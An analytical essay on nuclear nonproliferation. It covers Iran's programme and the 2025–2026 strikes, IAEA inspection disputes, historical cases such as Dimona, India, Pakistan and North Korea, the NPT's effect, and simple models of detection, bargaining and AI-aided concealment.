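The agreement that Iran reached with the United States and five other powers in 2015 had reduced the programme much more than sabotage did:

| | Before the agreement | Limit under the agreement | June 2025 |
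|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20 per cent, until January 2014 | 3.67 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes | 9.9 tonnes |
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | About 6,100 | Nearly 22,000 |
| US estimate of time to enrich enough for one bomb | Two to three months | About a year | Probably less than a week |

Inspectors could also follow Iran's uranium from the mills onwards and watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran would have needed separate, hidden supplies of uranium and centrifuge parts to run a secret enrichment plant. Opponents objected that the agreement's main limits would expire after ten or fifteen years and that it did not cover Iran's missiles.

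President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the deal's limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors have not been inside its centrifuge workshops since then, according to the IAEA's report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

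### Twelve days and a longer war

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA completed a long investigation of undeclared work in Iran. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* concludes that it found clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret weapons programme. The agency's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

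The June 2025 strikes on Iran knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute judged that this left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the plants Iran had been using. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. US officials disagreed about how long the damage would delay the programme. A leaked early assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years.

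IAEA inspectors left Iran by the end of June for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed in September on how inspectors might return, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's Board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium. By then, the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal had come back into force.

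The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Most of the new nuclear damage the IAEA lists was smaller than in 2025. Satellite pictures showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. However, a plant making heavy water, which some reactors need, was severely damaged.

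Fighting eased in April, and in June the two governments signed a preliminary agreement, but it soon collapsed. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, blamed the United States for resuming attacks three weeks later (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He was speaking against a resolution, and this is one side's account.

The war was still unresolved in early December, and an American naval blockade of Iran continued. On 1 December, Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement (CBS News, *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*). Three days later, he said renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

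### What inspectors still know

When the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. They no longer know how much there is or where it is. In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the location of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is unknown.

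In late 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought that all the 60 per cent uranium was still at the bombed sites, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one of them. Much of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellites had shown vehicles regularly near a tunnel entrance there, and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran refused, and satellite images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

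The agency also knows little about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran has told the agency that the plant was "subjected to" attack, but nobody from the agency has ever seen it. Its exact location and whether it contains nuclear material are unknown, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in the same tunnels.

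Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper based in London. His statement covers only sites the agency already knows about. In late November the Institute for Science and International Security described rapid construction at a fortified mountain site roughly halfway between Isfahan and Natanz. The site might be for missiles, but the institute could not exclude a nuclear purpose, the newspaper reported. Satellite images are good for finding tunnels, but it is hard to tell from them what a tunnel is for.

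Since the war began, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power station. The June 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities undamaged. Inspectors have gained no further access since the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

### The argument over access

Najafi argued in September that the attacks had made it physically impossible to give inspectors safe access. He relied on two rules of treaty law that let a state suspend an obligation if events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He noted that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He therefore blamed the attackers for the loss of knowledge about the uranium, and said the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material.

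France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They also cited the IAEA's view that there is now no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged sites.

Najafi is right that the bombing interrupted the inspections, and two of the governments demanding access have carried out or supported it. His safety argument is weaker for undamaged sites such as the Tehran research reactor, which inspectors have also been unable to visit during the current war. Iran's conditions for access have also changed. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said in November that the 2025 talks had dealt with safety and contamination, but that Iran now wanted a wider political agreement first. Later that month Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad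 Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

Iran also claims that inspections help its enemies choose targets. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, reports one such claim from 18 November and argues that openness is the best protection against attack. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said the agency probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. When the United States offered $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, Iran warned that the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote back that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

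Nobody has published evidence that IAEA inspectors supplied targets in Iran, and the main plants were too well known for an attacker to need their help. But the fear that inspections help attackers has some basis in history. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American intelligence had used the UN special commission in Iraq, which worked alongside the IAEA, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Two attacks on Iran also came within a day after IAEA findings. An air campaign takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the findings did not cause the attacks, although they may have helped to justify them.

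The editorial's answer is also too simple. Natanz and Fordow were both bombed even though Iran had declared them and admitted inspectors almost daily. Other governments might conclude that undeclared plants are safer. Eslami said Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats.

### Which programmes get attacked

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Their 2010 study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that attacks were more likely when the two countries had recently fought each other, when their foreign policies differed widely, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered striking China's programme in the 1960s, but neither did.

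Some attacks took place during wars already under way. Allied forces bombed and sabotaged a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's atomic research. Iran slightly damaged Osirak in September 1980, nine months before Israel destroyed it, and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr several times. A companion study by Kreps and Fuhrmann, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), found that attacks had a mixed record, though some delayed a programme.

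The effect of bombing nuclear facilities is hard to judge because attackers choose the governments they fear most, which are often the ones most determined to continue. A government that continues after an attack might have done so anyway, and one that stops may have done so for other reasons. Iraq's programme ended after a lost war and years of intrusive inspection, and Syria had little time to rebuild before its civil war. There are also so few cases that one more success or failure would change the overall result.

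### Fewer machines, missing uranium

The June 2025 strikes removed most of the centrifuges that Iran was known to have, but outsiders lost track of the uranium it had already enriched to 60 per cent. Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. By a standard calculation, uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons. A plant much smaller than Natanz could do the rest, and nobody outside Iran can say how many spare centrifuges it has, because inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops in 2021. Iran would then still have to build a weapon, which its government denies wanting.

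Supporters of the strikes can reply that the old situation was dangerous too. Inspectors knew where the uranium was, but if Iran had decided to enrich it further, other governments might have had only days to react. Now Iran would first have to recover the uranium, perhaps by digging out tunnels in view of satellites, and then find working centrifuges. This gives other governments more time, but only while somebody keeps watching and is prepared to attack again, and satellites are a poor substitute for seals, cameras and inspectors on site. By November 2026 the agency had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 18 months, although its goal is to check such material every month.

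Attacks on the unfinished reactors at Osirak and in Syria did not involve the same trade-off, because neither reactor had yet made any plutonium to lose. Iran, by contrast, had been enriching uranium for almost twenty years.

Grossi has suggested that Iran readmit inspectors in stages, without waiting for a peace agreement. If the containers are intact, inspectors could measure their contents and restore most of the old accounts. If bombs or collapsing tunnels have broken some of the containers open, the accounts may never balance. Even a tenth of the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is more than one significant quantity.

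## Why were Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea not stopped?

Other governments knew something about the nuclear programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea years before each country had a weapon, yet all four succeeded. The political scientist Vipin Narang has tried to explain why some states succeed and others do not. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) examines how states pursue nuclear weapons, whereas most earlier scholars had asked why states want them. Narang extended his answer in a 2022 book, *Seeking the Bomb*.

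### Four routes to a bomb

Narang describes four strategies for pursuing nuclear weapons. A hedging state develops the means to build a weapon but puts off deciding whether to build one. A sprinting state works openly and as fast as it can. In sheltered pursuit, a great power tolerates the programme because it needs the country for something else. A hiding state tries to finish before anyone finds out.

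*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022) sets out a short series of questions that sorts states among these strategies. The first is whether the state faces an acute threat. If it doesn't, Narang expects it to develop useful technology and go no further, like Argentina and Brazil. The second is whether a great power formally guarantees the state's security. If one does, the state will prepare in case the guarantee fails, as Japan has. If none does, the next question is whether the country's politicians agree that they want a bomb. Politicians in Sweden and Switzerland did not agree, so both countries stayed on the threshold.

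A state that faces a threat, lacks an ally's security guarantee and has political agreement at home will actively pursue a weapon. If it is too strong for others to stop by force or economic pressure, it can build as fast as possible. If it is vulnerable, it needs a great power to protect it while it builds, and without that protection it has to build in secret.

| Strategy | States that tried it | States that succeeded |
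|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | All six |
| Sheltered pursuit | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | All three |
| Hiding | Ten, including Iraq, Libya, South Africa, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan | South Africa |

The first two rows follow *A look at how countries go nuclear*, MIT's summary of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*. The count of ten hiders comes from Switzer's (2024) review of the book. Together, these counts cover all 19 states that Narang thinks tried to build weapons. He counts at least 29 that made some nuclear effort, so about ten only hedged. His totals differ slightly from Bleek's.

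Hiding has usually failed, but part of its contrast with sheltered pursuit comes from how Narang sorts the cases. South Korea and Taiwan both had American protection, but count as hiders because the United States stopped them. If it had tolerated their programmes, they would presumably count as sheltered. Counting such failures as hiding makes sheltered pursuit look more successful. MIT reports that Narang's model correctly predicts more than 85 per cent of the historical cases, but he developed it from the same history.

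Switzer adds that a signed guarantee matters less than whether a government believes its protector will honour it. President Park had a defence treaty with the United States and wanted a bomb anyway. Switzer therefore regards the theory as a useful rule of thumb. But he accepts Narang's main claim about the sheltered states, that the United States and China could have stopped Israel, Pakistan and North Korea and chose not to.

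### Eight visits to Dimona

In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a nuclear complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert. According to Burr, American diplomats first heard of it in the summer of 1960 from an American company official in Tel Aviv. A US government inquiry into the three-year delay, excerpted by the Institute for Palestine Studies, found that the evidence had been available but that the agencies had shared and analysed it badly.

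In December 1960 a US intelligence committee reported that Dimona would include a plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. The report was right, but Burr and Cohen found no later estimate that repeated this finding (*1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, 2024). Until the late 1960s, American analysts assumed Israel had not yet decided to build a separation plant.

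President Kennedy forced Israel to accept regular visits by American scientists, who went to Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. The Israelis told them Dimona was a research and training centre. Before each visit, staff spent weeks disguising the site, which had a six-storey separation plant underground. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reconstructs the deception from the visitors' reports.

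Israel finished the plutonium separation plant at Dimona by 1965, began producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966, and assembled two or three devices just before the war of June 1967. The American teams that visited in 1965, 1966 and 1967 found no sign of weapons work. In 1965 the Israelis said that the used fuel would probably go back to France, though they were preparing to separate its plutonium themselves. The 1966 team reported a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium since the previous visit, less than half a significant quantity. In April 1967 the team stated flatly that Dimona had no separation plant, finished or under construction.

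Two months before that visit, several Israelis had told the US embassy that the plant was complete or nearly complete, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence office thought some of this was plausible and wanted the next team to look into it. Historians do not know whether the team saw the warning. Some outsiders had also guessed correctly. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020) records that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told the embassy in January 1965 that he was nearly certain Israel had started a weapons project.

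### Nixon and Meir

By the time Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, senior American officials no longer believed that Israel's Dimona reactor was purely peaceful. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Yitzhak Rabin, its ambassador in Washington, took this to mean that Israel would not test a weapon or announce that it had one. Paul Warnke, who negotiated with him for the Pentagon, thought that having all the parts of a weapon already counted as introducing it.

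The United States had agreed to sell Israel Phantom fighter jets but had not yet delivered them. Pentagon leaders wanted to use the delivery to pressure Israel to halt its programme and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote that failing to press Israel would involve the United States "in a conspiracy" with it. Nixon overruled the Pentagon leaders, according to documents that Burr and the historian Avner Cohen published in 2014. Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, cared most about keeping the weapons secret, because "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

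Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September 1969. Nobody has found a record of what they agreed. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later papers that Meir promised not to test or declare a weapon, and that Nixon stopped pressing her. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the treaty. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling the mid-level officials who were still trying to arrange the next one.

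This was a choice, but Nixon made it two years after Israel had assembled its first devices. Narang's description of Israel as a sheltered state therefore fits the years after 1967 much better than the years when it was building the bomb, because Israel was then hiding its separation plant from the United States, the country supposedly sheltering it. If we count Israel as a hider, two hiders have succeeded instead of one.

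Narang could reply that the United States had never looked very hard. The January 1965 visit lasted only ten hours (Read 1965, *Memorandum on Dimona Inspection and Nuclear Proliferation in the Near East*). Members of the 1969 team complained that their government would not support "a real 'inspection' effort" in which they could ask directly relevant questions. As guests, they had few of the rights that IAEA inspectors have under a comprehensive agreement. The Americans failed to find the plant partly because Israel deceived them skilfully and partly because they had accepted visits that made deception easy.

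### India's peaceful explosive

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in the 1950s. The United States provided heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India separated the plutonium in its own plant. It had promised both countries that it would use their help for peaceful purposes, but neither arrangement gave inspectors a right to check.

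American officials told India in 1970 that they would not regard a nuclear explosive as a peaceful use, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning the next year. India disagreed, and when it later tested a device, it called it a peaceful explosive. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test could only have broken promises it had made to its suppliers.

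Canada suspended nuclear cooperation immediately after the test. The United States reacted mildly and kept supplying fuel for an Indian power station, although the test did lead to stricter rules among exporters. Narang classifies India as a sprinter, one of the countries too strong for others to stop, although India moved slowly and waited 24 years to test again.

A lack of will seems to be only part of the reason no government stopped India's 1974 nuclear test. Intelligence agencies knew that India could test but missed the preparations, so no government had the chance to make a last-minute threat. Canada and the United States had given up their best means of control much earlier, when they supplied the reactor and heavy water without insisting on inspections.

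### Pakistan and the Afghan war

At first the United States tried hard to stop Pakistan. In 1978, France backed out of a contract to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant under American pressure. In April 1979, the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan after learning that it was building a centrifuge plant.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Americans needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. Shaw recounts Narang's argument that the United States now put confronting the Soviet Union ahead of preventing a Pakistani bomb. In 1981 Congress let President Reagan waive the ban on aid to Pakistan for six years, and the United States and Pakistan agreed on a $3.2 billion package.

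In 1985 Congress made aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, kept making this certification through 1989, though by then Pakistan could probably have assembled a weapon quickly. A country that had all the parts but stored them separately arguably did not "possess" a device, so much depended on the meaning of that verb, as it did with Israel's promise not to "introduce" weapons.

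In 1987 American agents caught a man trying to buy special steel for Pakistan's centrifuges. Reagan found that the case required him to stop aid under another law, but he waived that law too. Bush refused to certify Pakistan in October 1990, twenty months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

Pakistan is the strongest of the four cases for the view that governments knew enough and chose not to act. It is less certain that acting would have worked. The United States cut off aid in 1979, but this did not stop the programme in the months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the longer cut-off after 1990 did not make Pakistan give up its weapons. In 1971 Pakistan had lost a war and, with East Pakistan's secession, more than half its population, and India had then tested a nuclear device. The American threat to withhold money was also weaker than the threat to abandon South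 Korea, which American troops were defending.

### North Korea's frozen reactor

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors found that its declaration of plutonium was false. In the spring of 1994 it removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how long they had been there. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site, but expected that a war could kill hundreds of thousands of people in South Korea.

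Instead, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant, stopped building two larger reactors, and put the fuel rods in storage under inspection. In return, it was to get fuel oil every year and eventually two power reactors of a type less convenient for making weapons.

The IAEA monitored the frozen sites for eight years under the Agreed Framework. Shaw calls the agreement a verified obstacle to making plutonium at Yongbyon, and complains that Narang gives it surprisingly little attention while praising the 2015 agreement with Iran. Both agreements relied on intrusive checks of a government the other side did not trust. But North Korea began working on uranium enrichment while the Agreed Framework was in force, and the United States was late in meeting its own commitments.

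In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment. The United States and its partners then stopped oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and separated the plutonium from its stored fuel rods. Its first test followed in October 2006. Other governments had known about each of these steps, often because North Korea announced them.

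Narang told MIT that North Korea could not have built its weapons if China had not sheltered it. According to Switzer's summary, China saw a nuclear North Korea as a tolerable trade-off because it would keep the United States and South Korea at bay. China could have cut off food and fuel, but that might have brought down the North Korean government. The United States also held back because it feared a war, which was a serious reason in 1994 regardless of what China thought.

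### When did they know?

Stopping a weapons program becomes harder and riskier the later a government discovers it, so failures of will and failures of detection are connected. If the United States had known about the separation plant in 1965, President Johnson could have asked Israel to stop before it had any plutonium, whereas Nixon would have had to ask it to give up finished weapons. In 1994 Clinton's advisers had to consider that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for a bomb or two, which made an attack more dangerous.

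Earlier knowledge might still have changed nothing. Johnson told Warnke in 1968 to stop arguing with Rabin over what "introduce" meant, which suggests he was not eager for a confrontation. The claim is persuasive for Pakistan, and for North Korea if "will" includes a willingness to risk a terrible war. It is much weaker for India, and the evidence is mostly against it for Israel before 1968.

### Has the treaty ever failed?

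Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sometimes argue that it has never failed, because no state has built a nuclear weapon while a member. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. South Africa took its bombs apart before joining, and North Korea tested its first bomb more than three years after announcing that it had left.

No state is known to have built its first nuclear weapon while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea may be an exception, because some American intelligence estimates considered it likely that the country had secretly assembled a weapon in the 1990s. The record also partly reflects who joined, since governments that wanted to keep the option of a bomb had a good reason to stay out. It also counts only finished weapons, and so leaves out the secret weapons programmes that Iraq and Libya ran as members. Iraq's ended after it lost a war, and Libya's ended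 through a negotiated deal.

In North Korea's case, the argument looks like a technicality. In 2003 it separated plutonium from fuel rods that had been in its reactor while it was a member of the treaty. The treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before it took effect, so in 2003 it claimed to need only one more day. The other members have never formally agreed on whether it left. If this counts as a success for the treaty, then any member could assemble everything it needed for a bomb, give notice, and build one, and the treaty would still count as successful.

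The treaty's inspectors did detect North Korea's false declaration. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993, thirteen years before its first nuclear test.

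## How much did monitoring contribute?

Finding a nuclear weapons programme does not always stop it, as North Korea showed. But monitoring may also have kept some states from starting one.

### Four ways it could matter

Monitoring here means everything the IAEA and foreign governments do to learn about a country's nuclear programme, from inspections to satellites and spies. It could have kept down the number of nuclear states in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

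Monitoring could reveal a programme in time for somebody to stop it. Where that happened, the records should show a report of the discovery, then a threat or an offer, and then a halt, as they do for South Korea and Taiwan. But of the 21 states that considered nuclear weapons and never got them, only six or seven started a dedicated programme, so catching programmes already under way cannot explain most of the 21 cases.

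Monitoring could also deter governments from starting a weapons program. The best evidence would be cabinet papers showing that ministers decided against a bomb because they expected other countries to find out. Such deterrence usually leaves no visible record. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), an essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls this "silent evidence".

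A government that expects others to be watching may hide its plants, buy parts through middlemen and avoid the quickest technology. These precautions should make its programme slow and technically unusual. Iraq's programme fit this description after 1981, when it turned to enriching uranium with magnets. But bad management also makes programmes slow, and the slowdown that Hymans found began about twenty years before inspections became strict.

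Monitoring could also reassure rivals that would otherwise build their own bomb. If so, we would expect pairs of rivals to hold back together and cite each other's openness, much as Argentina and Brazil did. Kaplow (2015) argues that even agreements that attract only states already willing to comply can be useful in this way. Other governments can infer something about what a state wants from the combination of agreements it has joined.

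### Long programmes have more chances to leak

Suppose that a secret programme has the same chance p of exposure every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of exposure within T years is then

1 − (1 − p)^T

If p, the chance of exposure in any one year, is 10 per cent, the chance of exposure is 52 per cent over 7 years and 83 per cent over 17. By Hymans's count, successful projects took about 7 years on average before 1970 and about 17 after.

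The 10 per cent figure is an illustration, but it is close to the historical record. In the twelve programmes listed earlier, outsiders got direct evidence an average of about eleven years after the start, or roughly 9 per cent a year. Many of the dates are uncertain, and the list leaves out any programme that nobody found, so the true figure could be lower.

The formula also shows that secrecy can backfire by slowing the work. If hiding a programme cuts the yearly risk of exposure from 10 to 5 per cent but extends the work from 7 years to 17, the total chance of exposure rises from 52 to 58 per cent. To keep the total at 52 per cent, secrecy would have to cut the yearly risk to about 4 per cent.

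The yearly risk of detection rises as a programme grows, because a reactor is much harder to hide than a few physicists in an office. Exposure therefore tends to come late, when there is less time to act. If other governments need three years' warning, a constant 10 per cent yearly risk of detection gives them enough time in 34 per cent of 7-year programmes and 77 per cent of 17-year ones.

The chances of detection in different years are not independent either, because analysts who are looking for the wrong thing will probably miss a weapons programme every year. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on buying a large reactor. By then Iraq was working on enrichment instead.

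Suppose that half of all programmes have a 20 per cent yearly risk of exposure and the other half have none. The average yearly risk at the start is still 10 per cent, but only 49 per cent of programmes would be exposed within 17 years. The formula also doesn't account for what happens after exposure. Pakistan built a bomb even though its programme was exposed early.

### Are closely watched programmes less successful?

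The account of the CIA's mistake about Iraq comes from Nicholas Miller's article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which argues that building nuclear power stations makes a country easier to watch. The country has to buy equipment abroad, its reactors and scientists are obvious targets for spies, and its suppliers usually insist on inspections.

Miller tested this on sixty declassified US intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8 per cent of assessments when the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and in 51.5 per cent when it did not. The United States also imposed sanctions on countries with power reactors in 29 per cent of the years in which they pursued weapons, compared with 8.9 per cent for countries without power reactors. Both differences remained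 when Miller controlled for the period and for whether the country was an American ally or adversary.

However, analysts were hardly more accurate about countries with power reactors. They were right about 37 per cent of the time for those countries and 33 per cent for the others. They overestimated the weapons programmes of countries with reactors 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for the others. The reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much better informed. The samples are also small. The rates of underestimation work out at 4 of 27 assessments for countries with reactors and 17 of 33 for the others. Miller warns that governments do not declassify documents at random, so some embarrassing misses may still be secret.

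Miller then compared success rates. Four of the nine states that pursued weapons alongside a power programme got them, compared with three of the eight without one. Power stations provide trained staff and a possible source of plutonium, so Miller infers that outside scrutiny and pressure offset these advantages. That is plausible, but seventeen cases are too few to establish it. North Korea briefly had power reactors under construction, and counting it as a state with a power programme changes the success rates to 50 per cent with a programme and 28.5 per cent without.

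Some of the restraint came from dependence on foreign fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The Americans knew from monitoring when to make demands, but Taiwan had a reason to agree because it needed the fuel.

### Does the treaty make a difference?

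The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections, but it is hard to measure their effect by comparing members with non-members, because governments chose whether to join. If, for example, twenty out of a hundred states want a bomb and only the other eighty join, no member will ever build one, even if the treaty has no effect.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers thirteen statistical studies of the link between the treaty and proliferation. Six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

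The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, partly from its general willingness to commit to treaties, and then matched members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. In this comparison, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any one year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

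This is a large difference, and CSIS calls the finding the most credible statistical answer so far. A factor that Fuhrmann and Lupu did not measure would need a very strong influence to reverse the result. Leaders' secret intentions are an obvious candidate, because a leader who secretly wants a bomb has every reason to look like one who does not. A critic in a Stanton Foundation memo adds that the result is only a correlation and ignores the difference between signing and ratifying the treaty.

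Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect of the whole treaty, which combines monitoring with access to civilian technology, the disapproval a violator would face, and pressure from powerful members. The arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the United States and the Soviet Union had colluded to restrain other countries, including their own allies. CSIS finds this convincing for the Cold War but notes that it does not explain why the treaty lasted, or why France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined afterwards.

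### Watching, bargaining and war

Some researchers use mathematical models of bargaining to work out what effect monitoring should have. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state working on a bomb while another watches with imperfect information. In the model, unless the two states make a deal, the second waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks.

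A simplified example shows why waiting can make sense. Suppose a state would lose 20 units by attacking its rival's nuclear programme and 100 units if the rival built a bomb. If the programme has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding this year, the state loses 5 units on average by waiting, so attacking is not worth it. If the chance rises to 30 per cent, it loses 30 units on average by waiting, so it attacks.

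The watching state has to estimate that chance. If its estimate is too low, its rival may surprise it with a finished bomb, and if it is too high, it may start a war over a programme that barely exists. Bas and Coe show that both mistakes can happen by bad luck, even when no one acts foolishly. India's test in 1974 resembles the first mistake, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 resembles the second.

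Better monitoring should reduce both kinds of mistake, and so let governments wait more safely. But Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* suggests it may also have unwanted effects, noting that a policy meant to discourage one state can encourage another. One possible reason is that a government confident in its intelligence will wait longer before attacking, which gives the programme more time to finish.

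In a later paper, Bas and Coe concluded that the two sides are most likely to agree to stop a programme either early, when it is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. An early deal is backed by the threat of sanctions and a late one by the threat of immediate conflict. But the late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one has a reason to refuse an early offer and keep working. Libya's bargain in 2003 looks like an early deal, and Iran's in 2015 like a late one.

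Both sides also have to agree on how to check a deal. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that the difficulty of doing this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but what they learn could also help an enemy plan an attack. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough access to reveal cheating. One of their examples is Iraq after 1991, where American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

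Inspectors can count fuel at a civilian reactor without learning much of military value, so inspections there hardly conflict with a state's need for secrecy. The conflict is much greater when inspectors want to search a military base for a hidden plant. This may help explain why most states accept routine inspections of declared plants, while requests to visit suspected secret sites have led to long disputes with North Korea, Syria and Iran.

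### AI that hides and AI that finds

Most of this evidence comes from a time when a weapons programme needed many specialists and large, conspicuous sites. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) consider whether AI could make programmes easier to hide. They are most concerned about language models that could replace some of the practical skill that programmes have lacked, especially when combined with 3D printing.

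Their model gives concealment a score of 20 today and detection a score of 50. Concealment then improves quickly before levelling off towards 120, because even excellent AI could not remove the physical limits on producing nuclear material. Detection improves only in occasional jumps, as it has in the past after crises. The chance of detecting a secret attempt is

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × lead))

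where the lead is the concealment score minus the detection score. If concealment is 10 points behind, the chance of detection is about 98 per cent. It falls to 55 per cent when the scores are equal, and to 12 per cent when concealment is 10 points ahead. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. The table shows that date, worked out from their equations, and the number of undetected attempts they expect over ten years. The last column assumes three large improvements in detection, in years 1, 3 and 6.

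| Concealment score initially doubles every | Overtakes detection after | Undetected attempts in ten years | With large investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

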